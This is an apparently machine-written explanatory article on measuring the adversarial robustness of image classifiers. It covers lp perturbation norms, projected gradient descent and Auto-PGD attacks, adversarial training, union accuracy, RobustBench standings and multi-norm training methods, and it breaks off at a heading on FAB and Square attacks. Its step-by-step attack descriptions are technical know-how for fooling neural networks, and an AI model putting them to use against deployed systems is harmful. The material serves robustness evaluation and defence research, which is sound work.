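# Measuring the adversarial robustness of neural networks under several norms and semantic attacks

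## Adversarial examples, perturbation norms and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to give correct answers on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors. An altered input that causes an error while staying within stated limits is called an adversarial example. In image recognition, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. The undefended network listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, correctly labels 94.78 percent of unaltered test images but none after an attacker slightly alters each one.

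To measure robustness, an evaluator has to decide which input alterations count, search for those that cause errors, and report how often the network's output is still correct. Each step can inflate the reported accuracy. The result also depends heavily on which alterations are included, because a network that is robust to one kind may fail under another.

### Classifiers, losses and threat models

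An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. The prediction is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, is another list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as the matching input value increases. An attacker changes the image to raise the loss while keeping θ fixed, whereas training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images.

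Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, define a successful adversarial perturbation as an alteration δ, drawn from an allowed set Δ, for which

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Evaluators normally choose Δ so that y is still the correct label for every image in it. Otherwise the test could count a correct answer as an error, such as when a classifier labels a picture "dog" after an attacker has repainted it as a dog.

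A threat model specifies what Δ contains and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and must either query the network many times or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported that their defended network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64 percent against black-box transfer attacks. RobustBench assumes white-box access.

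### Four ways to measure an alteration

Most threat models limit the size of δ, and a norm is a rule for computing that size. Four are in common use.

The l0 norm counts the values that change. A small l0 limit lets the attacker repaint a few spots in any colours but not touch the rest. Strictly, l0 is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double the count, but it is conventionally called one. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so the attacker can make a few strong marks or spread the same total thinly. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, and a typical l2 perturbation is a soft pattern, stronger in some regions than others. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, so the attacker can add a faint grain to the whole picture as long as no value changes by more than the limit.

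Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, group l2 and l-infinity as measures of dense perturbations and l0 and l1 as measures of sparse ones. They point out that available benchmarks omit sparse perturbations.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The customary l-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use. Changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.031 × √3,072, about 1.74, and an l1 norm of 0.031 × 3,072, about 96. The customary budgets for those norms are much lower, at 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. Changing 254 values by 8/255 uses up the l2 budget, and changing 382 uses up the l1 budget.

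The sets overlap near the original image, but each includes images that none of the others include. For example, an l1 attacker may switch twelve values from 0 to 1, which the l-infinity set excludes because each change is about thirty times its limit.

| Alteration | Largest change (limit 0.031) | l2 length (limit 0.5) | l1 sum (limit 12) | Allowed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | l-infinity only |
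| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | l1 only |
| One value by 0.1, all others by 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 24.7 | l2 only |
| Every value by 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 3.1 | all three |

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), a method for training against several norms at once, uses these same three budgets and treats the trade-off between l1 and l-infinity robustness as the main one. The l2 set lies mostly inside the convex hull of the other two, so blends of an allowed l1 perturbation and an allowed l-infinity perturbation cover nearly all of it. The third row of the table is such a blend. However, because a deep network is not a linear function, resistance to two perturbations does not ensure resistance to a mixture of them.

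### Projected gradient descent

Within the allowed set, the attacker wants the alteration that makes the loss as large as possible. No formula delivers it for a deep network, so attackers climb towards it. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which moves every value by the whole budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects the result after each one. (The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss.) For an l-infinity budget the update that Mądry and colleagues use is

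xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. A run goes like this:

1. Pick a random starting point x₀ within the budget around the original image.
2. Pass the current image through the network, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to the image.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each value up or down by α accordingly.
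4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to that limit, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then restart from new random points if time allows. One misclassified image from any run is enough.

For example, a colour value that starts at 0.500 may range from 0.469 to 0.531. If the random start moves it to 0.510, the step size is 2/255 and the gradient stays positive, the next three steps take it to 0.518, 0.526 and 0.534, and the projection then returns it to 0.531. The attack updates all 3,072 values in this way at the same time. Under an l2 budget, each step is the gradient rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

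To test how good PGD's solutions are, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

The conjecture needs some care in practice. A worked example in RobustBench's documentation runs a simple PGD attack on 50 CIFAR-10 images against a well-known defended network and gets a robust accuracy of 58 percent. Two stronger attacks, run one after the other on the same images, cause three more to be misclassified and lower the figure to 52 percent. Both are refinements of PGD that set the step size automatically, so the example suggests a problem with carelessly chosen settings more than with PGD itself.

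### Adversarial training

The same search serves for defence. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each image that the threat model allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs some steps of PGD on each, updates θ on the altered images with their original labels, and moves on to the next batch. Every PGD step costs a full pass forward and backward through the network, so ten steps make training roughly ten times as expensive.

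If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the resulting loss close to zero, no alteration in Δ could fool the network on the training images. PGD finds only a good local maximum, so the trained network's resistance is unproven. Training also targets only alterations in Δ, so this resistance may not extend to others.

Adversarial training also reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On unaltered images, the defended CIFAR-10 models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on average under the l-infinity threat model. Those for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, were less accurate by 8.5 points. About half of the architecture matches are approximate, but all of the ImageNet ones are exact.

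### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every alteration in Δ. An image the network gets wrong without any alteration counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on every allowed alteration of each image. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard for norm-limited sets, even with single-layer networks, so evaluators compute bounds instead. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the network fails on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured by attack can therefore count vulnerable images as safe, which makes it an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues measured 46 percent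 for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and the RobustBench entry for their paper now lists 44.04 percent.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget changes the prediction. The method may fail to find a proof for an image that is safe, so the certified share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds are usually far apart. One exception is a small network on the leaderboard that was trained with certification in mind. Its certified accuracy is 32.24 percent and its accuracy under attack is 32.64 percent, which fixes the true value to within 40 of the 10,000 test images. The trade-off is an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73 percent.

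Robust accuracy is also specific to one perturbation budget, ε. It equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot increase as ε grows. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, because the curves of two models can cross. When they moved ε away from the leaderboard's reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the l2 ranking.

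### Union accuracy

Real attackers have no reason to keep to one norm, so Jiang and Singh evaluate against the union of the l1, l2 and l-infinity sets, each with its own budget. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under all three norms. When measured with attacks, it is an upper bound on the true value because the attacks may miss adversarial examples.

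A model's accuracies under separate norms do not determine its union accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly under all of them. Suppose a model is tested on 100 images and has 60 percent accuracy under l-infinity attacks, 65 percent under l2 and 50 percent under l1, so it fails on 40, 35 and 50 images. If the l-infinity failures are images 1 to 40, the l2 failures 41 to 75 and the l1 failures 51 to 100, the model fails on every image under at least one norm and union accuracy is 0. If the 50 l1 failures include all the failures under the other two norms, the model classifies the remaining 50 images correctly under every attack and union accuracy is 50 percent. Any whole percentage in between is also possible.

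Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single score. With three norms, it also cannot fall below the sum of the scores minus 200 percent, but this lower bound is useful only when the scores are high. The average of the three scores here is 58.3 percent, which is higher than the maximum possible union accuracy.

Separate accuracies for each attack only give a range for a model's union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack. Finding the exact value requires saved results for each image under each attack. Jiang and Singh report union accuracies of up to 53.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 29.1 percent on ImageNet.

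### RobustBench and its current standings

RobustBench was created because published robustness figures were often wrong. By 2021 the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, and many defences had made the usual attacks fail without making the network robust. The maintainers test every submitted model themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The perturbation budgets are also fixed, at 8/255 under l-infinity and 0.5 under l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under l-infinity for ImageNet. The maintainers admit only networks that have usable gradients, behave the same way on every run, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because no standard attack gives reliable results on other networks. When an outside evaluator finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, they record it as the best known value and rank the model by it.

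The leading entries are below. The CIFAR-10 l-infinity row comes from the leaderboard, and the other two come from a copy of the project's model tables in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a page in an index of open-source software.

| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
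| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The first of these networks was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the CIFAR-10 set, and it still fails on more than a quarter of the test images. The ImageNet leader uses the adversarial pre-training method from *MIMIR* (2023), in which the network reconstructs partly masked images, with a penalty on how much information its internal representation carries about the adversarial input. The runner-up has 59.56 percent, a gap of six images on the 5,000 that the project's sample ImageNet command uses.

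Ranking the networks by AutoAttack alone would change their order. On CIFAR-10, a network called MeanSparse scores 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, ahead of the leader, but an attack fitted to its design lowered its score to 73.10 percent and put it second. On ImageNet, a MeanSparse network drops from 62.12 percent to 58.92 percent, and from first place to third. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack scores and therefore names MeanSparse the most robust model on both datasets.

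The leaderboard is also ageing and incomplete. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that its newest model dates from 2024. Its ImageNet table lacks the very large networks from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024). These networks reached about 71 percent robust accuracy under l-infinity AutoAttack, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record.

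## Why robustness under one norm does not carry over to another

RobustBench ranks networks under one norm at a time, and a high rank under l-infinity is weak evidence of robustness under l1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, that had been adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 48.1 percent under l-infinity attacks and 59.8 percent under l2 attacks, but only 7.7 percent under l1 attacks.

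### Scores of single-norm models under other norms

Two other groups ran the same kind of test. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, attacked 1,000 test images with PGD in each norm and with several other methods, some of them gradient-free, using ten restarts. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, used APGD, a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically, with ten steps by default. Croce and Hein used two versions of APGD. All the networks below are 18-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10, tested at the usual budgets, except that Maini and colleagues used 0.03 instead of 8/255.

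| Trained against | Tested by | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Croce and Hein | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| l-infinity | Maini and colleagues | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l-infinity | Yan and colleagues | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| l2 | Maini and colleagues | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| l1 | Yan and colleagues | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
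| l1 | Maini and colleagues | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Excluding the last row, accuracy under l2 hardly depends on the training norm, while l1 and l-infinity training each protect poorly against the other norm. Union accuracy is almost equal to the lowest single score, so nearly every image classified correctly under the most damaging norm is also classified correctly under the others. The last row probably reflects a weak training attack as much as the norm itself, because that network resisted the l1 version of PGD reasonably well but failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

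*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten models from the public RobustBench leaderboard lose 23.5 points on average when tested under the worst of several norms instead of l-infinity alone.

### A setting in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Better training might close such gaps, or there might be a limit that no training can pass. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a limit exists in a simple statistical setting. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

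- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

The strong feature x₀ predicts the label by itself with accuracy p₀. Each of the other features is weak, but together they are informative. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and α = 2, the mean η is about 0.036. The sign of one weak feature then matches the label 51.4 percent of the time, and the sign of the sum of all the weak features matches it 97.7 percent of the time.

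The two kinds of feature are vulnerable to different attacks. Reversing x₀ takes a change of 2 in a single value, which is small in l1 but far beyond a small l-infinity budget. Reversing the weak features takes a shift of 2η in each. In the example, these shifts have an l-infinity size of only 0.072 but an l1 size of about 222.

The theorem gives the attacker an l-infinity budget of 2η or an l1 budget of 2. It states that the average of the two error rates is at least one half for every classifier, so the two accuracies add up to at most 100 percent. A classifier that always answers +1 does equally well, with 50 percent under each attack. The proof compares two specific attacks:

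1. The l-infinity attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature. The weak features now look exactly like those of the opposite label, and x₀ is unchanged.
2. The l1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀ and leaves the weak features alone.
3. Take an input with label +1 after the l-infinity attack. Its strong feature follows the distribution for +1 and its weak features follow the distribution for −1. An input with label −1 has the same distribution after the l1 attack. No classifier can tell these two inputs apart, yet their correct labels differ.
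4. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the mirror case, with the strong feature of −1 and the weak features of +1. Its accuracy is ½(1 + a − b) under the l-infinity attack and ½(1 + b − a) under the l1 attack. The sum is 1 whatever a and b are.
5. Other attacks within the budgets may do more damage, so the sum of the true robust accuracies is at most 1.

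The argument holds regardless of the classifier's size or the amount of training data. It also extends to other pairs of norms lp and lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2.

A second theorem replaces l1 with rotations and small shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, let x₀ vary slightly around y, and model a rotation or shift as a rearrangement that can move x₀ to any of N positions. A classifier can resist rotations and shifts by ignoring those positions, but then it relies on the weak features, which l-infinity noise reverses. Any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels, N is 49. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can each keep their error below 10 percent, one against the noise and the other against the shifts, but any single classifier has an average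 error of at least about 42.5 percent.

### What the theorem leaves out

The result depends mostly on the assumption that no feature in the data model survives both attacks. Photographs may well contain such features. Because perturbations within the usual budgets leave the correct label unchanged, a classifier robust under every norm should exist in principle, even if nobody knows how to train it. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the model's weak features.

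The impossibility result also depends on the budgets, because it holds only when the noise is strong enough to reverse the weak features completely. Tramèr and Boneh show that if the l-infinity budget is 1.5η instead of 2η, some classifier keeps its error against the union to 35 percent or less, even with the l1 budget raised to 3 (again for α = 2 and at least 200 weak features).

In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, the trade-off looks much milder than in the theorem. They trained a network against both l-infinity perturbations of 4/255 and l1 perturbations of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Its accuracy was 65.7 percent under the first and 62.5 percent under the second, a total of 128 percent. Networks trained for only one of these norms reached 71.0 and 66.2 percent on their own norm, so training for both lowered accuracy by about five points and four points, respectively.

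In the theorem, resisting one attack means failing under the other, but on CIFAR-10 most images were robust to both attacks or to neither. Union accuracy was 61.1 percent, close to the maximum of 62.5 percent allowed by the accuracies under each attack alone. It would have been about 41 percent if failures under the two attacks were independent. The network also reached 100 percent accuracy on its training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new ones. This points more to difficulty generalising from limited data than to a conflict that no network could resolve.

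### Attackers who mix perturbation types

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one perturbation type for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who splits the budget between two types, using a fraction β for one and 1 − β for the other, and who can choose a different β for each image.

Mixing lp perturbations gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. The classifier's score is w·x + b, so a perturbation r changes it by w·r. A mixture βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ of two full-size perturbations changes it by β(w·r₁) + (1 − β)(w·r₂), a weighted average that cannot exceed the larger of the two changes. The same holds for a network that is linear throughout the allowed region around each image. For both kinds of model, robustness to the union of lp sets therefore implies robustness to mixtures.

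A non-linear classifier has no such protection. In the example with an l-infinity budget of 1.5η and an l1 budget of 3, an attacker can combine an l-infinity perturbation of η, two thirds of the first budget, with an l1 perturbation of 1, one third of the second. Together, they set x₀ to 0 and remove the mean of every weak feature. This leaves only noise unrelated to the label, so every classifier drops to 50 percent accuracy. Against either attack alone at full budget, a well-chosen classifier keeps at least 65 percent accuracy.

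Combining l-infinity noise with rotation gives a stronger attack than either alone, even against linear classifiers, under a mild condition on the weights. A rotation moves features around, so its effect does not scale smoothly with its budget. The most damaging rotation may move the feature x₀ by only one position, which uses little of the spatial budget and leaves most of the noise budget available.

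The measurements roughly agree. Tramèr and Boneh tested networks trained against both types of perturbation, using 1,000 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.7 percent when the attacker could use either noise or rotation, and 56.0 percent when the attacker could combine them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 83.8 and 62.6 percent. Mixing l-infinity and l1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. Tramèr and Boneh count this result as agreement with the linear case, though the difference is 31 images. Either the network is only approximately linear or the mixed attack searched a little better. Evaluators who test the lp norms separately can therefore expect mixtures of them to add a few failures, but if they include rotations, they have to test rotation and noise together.

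### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to three norms. Both run a separate attack in each norm on every training image. The average strategy, AVG, then trains on all the resulting examples, while the worst-case strategy, MAX, trains only on the example with the highest loss. Suppose the losses for an image are 0.5 under l-infinity, 0.6 under l2 and 2.5 under l1. AVG uses all three examples, so its average loss can fall even if the network stays weak under l1, as long as it improves under the other norms. MAX uses only the l1 example, which matches the goal of high union accuracy. Both strategies take nearly three times as much computation as training for one norm.

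Maini and colleagues objected that each attack in these strategies follows its own norm to the end and ignores the room that the other norms allow. Their multi steepest descent, or MSD, builds a single perturbation instead. At every step it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Form three candidate steps from it. The l-infinity candidate moves every value by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, the l2 candidate follows the gradient itself, and the l1 candidate changes only the values with the largest gradient entries.
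3. Project each candidate back into the allowed set for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.

The path can therefore switch norms. Because the three candidates share one gradient, training takes about twice as much computation as single-norm training.

Maini and colleagues also found MSD easier to tune. On MNIST, MAX exceeded 40 percent union accuracy in only a tenth of the training settings they tried, whereas MSD exceeded 50 percent in about 40 percent of them. Gradient masking was partly responsible for the trouble with MAX and AVG on MNIST, and Tramèr and Boneh had already found it in their MNIST models.

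Croce and Hein then reduced the computation to that of training for one norm. Their extreme norm adversarial training, E-AT, leaves out l2 and alternates between l1 and l-infinity attacks. They argue from geometry that robustness to those two attacks also provides most of the l2 robustness. They also showed that E-AT can start from a trained network. Three more epochs, or passes through the training data, raised the union accuracy of their l-infinity ResNet-18 from 7.7 to 42.2 percent. MAX reached the same figure and MSD reached 42.6, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. An epoch took 160 seconds with E-AT, 306 with MSD and 466 with MAX.

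RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a penalty on differences between the class probabilities for an image's l-infinity and l1 adversarial examples, applied only when the network classifies the image correctly under the l-infinity attack. The penalty is meant to reduce how much robustness to one norm the network loses when it trains against the other. RAMP also computes an update from ordinary training and, layer by layer, blends into the adversarial update the part that points in the same direction.

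### Comparing union accuracies

The table gives union accuracies on CIFAR-10 for networks trained from scratch. Tramèr and Boneh used a wide residual network, and the others used an 18-layer residual network.

| Reported by | Budgets: l-infinity, l2, l1 | Attacks | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | 4/255, none, 7.8 | PGD for l-infinity, three attacks for l1; 1,000 images | MAX 61.1%, AVG 59.4% |
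| Maini and colleagues | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | PGD in each norm and a battery of others; 1,000 images | MSD 47.0%, AVG 40.6%, MAX 34.9% |
| Croce and Hein | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | Two versions of APGD | MAX 44.0%, MSD 43.9%, E-AT 42.4%, AVG 40.1% |
| Jiang and Singh | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | AutoAttack | RAMP 44.6% |

The table's 61.1 percent was measured with half the usual l-infinity budget, a smaller l1 budget and no l2 attack, so the lower figures after 2019 do not show that the field went backwards. Comparisons within a row also depend on how carefully each method was tuned. MSD led MAX by 12 points in the tests of Maini and colleagues but trailed it by 0.1 when Croce and Hein trained both. RAMP leads MAX by 0.6 points, about as much as its results vary across five runs.

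Both RAMP and E-AT scored higher on CIFAR-10 with a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 pre-trained with extra data. After fine-tuning, RAMP reached 53.3 percent under AutoAttack, its best CIFAR-10 result, and E-AT reached 51.6 percent. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, RAMP reached 29.1 percent and E-AT 23.4 percent after one epoch of fine-tuning a small transformer.

Changing the budgets can also change which norm limits union accuracy. When Jiang and Singh lowered the l-infinity budget to 2/255, RAMP's union accuracy when trained from scratch rose to 59.1 percent, and l1 became the limiting norm. When they restored the l-infinity budget to 8/255 and raised the l2 budget to 1.5, union accuracy fell to 37.1 percent for RAMP and 25.5 percent for E-AT. E-AT did worse because it never trains on l2 examples, a shortcut that works at the customary budgets but fails when l2 becomes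 the hardest norm.

### Methods from 2026

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound on how much robust error can grow between training images and new ones, which depends partly on how strongly the network's weights correlate with one another. S2O estimates that correlation from the last layer's activations and adds a penalty for it to the training loss. Jin and colleagues added S2O to RAMP on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack. Union accuracy rose from 59.1 to 59.9 percent at budgets of 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and from 37.1 to 37.5 percent at 8/255, 1.5 and 12. Jin and colleagues give no multi-norm result for the customary budgets. Their RAMP figures are identical to those Jiang and Singh published, so they probably come from that paper rather than from a new training run under the same conditions.

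Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary training choices. Yan and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on a mixture of l-infinity and l1 examples and changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Union accuracy was 40.37 percent with stochastic gradient descent, 39.27 percent with Muon and 36.53 percent with AdamW. With stochastic gradient descent, it fell to 35.07 percent when they tested the final network instead of the best one saved during training.

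Another approach is to keep several specialised sets of weights and choose between them for each input. This is risky because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither. Zhang and Wang (2026) try to limit that risk in *Robust CurveMoE*. They train one network against l1 and another against l-infinity, then learn a curve of intermediate weights that joins the two. Networks near each end are more robust under the norm used there, and those in between tend to do better under l2. From the networks whose worst single-norm accuracy is within two points of the best on the curve, they pick four specialists, one each for unaltered images, l1, l2 and l-infinity. The final model has one shared copy of most layers and four versions, called experts, of each of the three layers that matter most for robustness. At each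 of those three layers, a small component called a router selects one expert for each input.

Zhang and Wang measured union accuracy with AutoAttack and compared the model with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method that deploys a single network from such a curve. They did not compare it with E-AT or RAMP. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

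| Dataset and network | Budgets: l-infinity, l2, l1 | Robust CurveMoE | ERMC | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 18.23% | 15.86% | 15.21% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 4/255, 2, 75 | 39.65% | 37.52% | 35.84% |

The ImageNet-100 figures are not comparable with RAMP's 29.1 percent, because that result was measured on full ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, and with an l1 budget more than three times as large.

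The model's lead on CIFAR-100 may disappear under a better attack. Zhang and Wang also tried an l-infinity attack that pushes the router towards the l1 expert while making that expert fail. They report 14.58 percent accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-100. If that figure is for the whole model, as their description suggests, the model's union accuracy is at most 14.58 percent, below the scores of both baselines. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the same attack was 38.18 percent, which keeps the model ahead of ERMC by less than a point. When Zhang and Wang relaxed the admission rule from two points to ten on ImageNet-100, accuracy under the standard l-infinity test rose to 47.53 percent, while accuracy under the router attack fell to 15.67 percent.

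## Attacks that search within a norm limit

The l1-trained network of Maini and colleagues resisted PGD well but failed against attacks that use no gradients. Any robust accuracy measured with attacks depends in this way on which search the evaluator runs. Evaluators use two families of search.

A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, increases the model's loss to find any perturbation within a preset norm limit ε that causes an error.

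A minimum-norm attack has no budget. It looks for the smallest alteration that causes an error:

min over δ of ‖δ‖, with argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

A fixed-budget attack either finds or fails to find an adversarial example for each image at one ε. A minimum-norm attack returns the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation it finds, which the evaluator can then compare with any ε. Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack are fixed-budget attacks.

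### Auto-PGD

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to run without tuning. They blamed many inflated robustness figures on PGD's cross-entropy loss and fixed step size. The evaluator has to choose the step size for every defence, and with a fixed step the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a longer run is not much stronger than a short one.

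Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, needs only a number of iterations. It starts with steps large enough to cross the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε.
2. Take PGD steps, giving each new move a weight of 0.75 and the previous move a weight of 0.25. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since.
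4. After halving, continue from the image with the highest loss.

The first checkpoint comes after 22 percent of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. A run of 100 iterations has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size stays at 2ε after the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss.

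Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, giving each attack the same number of iterations. With cross-entropy loss, APGD found a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks. Where APGD did worse, the best attack was usually PGD with a fixed step of 2ε, which works badly on most other networks. Croce and Hein suspect that these networks suffer from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for attacks, and that such large steps succeed because they amount to a random search.

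The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Averaged over the 43 networks, robust accuracy was 54.00 percent under APGD with cross-entropy and 54.84 percent under the PGD version that most often did best. Changing APGD's loss lowered the average to 48.53 percent.

### Cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio

Write z_i for the network's score for class i, also known as a logit, and p_i for the probability computed from it. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

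CE = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_i),

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i, where the second sum runs over the wrong classes.

If the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other p_i is almost 0, so every term of the gradient is close to zero. Limited numerical precision may then round these terms to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A defence can cause this without making the network more robust. For example, if three classes have scores 5, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.14 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no predictions, but it reduces the probabilities of the wrong classes to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

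The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids the problem because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. With s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ as the scores in descending order,

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (s₁ − s₃), where the maximum is over the wrong classes.

In the example, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. It lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score. The denominator uses the third-highest score because s₁ − s₂ would equal the numerator for every correctly classified image, making the loss constant.

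AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

DLR-T = −(z_y − z_t) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2).

Averaging the third- and fourth-highest scores keeps the loss from being constant when t ranks third. The attack succeeds if the network makes any error, even if it chooses a class other than t.

An attack's loss function can greatly affect how robust a network appears. One CIFAR-10 network from 2019 classified 81.30 percent of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67 percent under APGD with cross-entropy, but 41.16 percent under targeted APGD with the DLR loss.

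### FAB, Square and the order of the attacks

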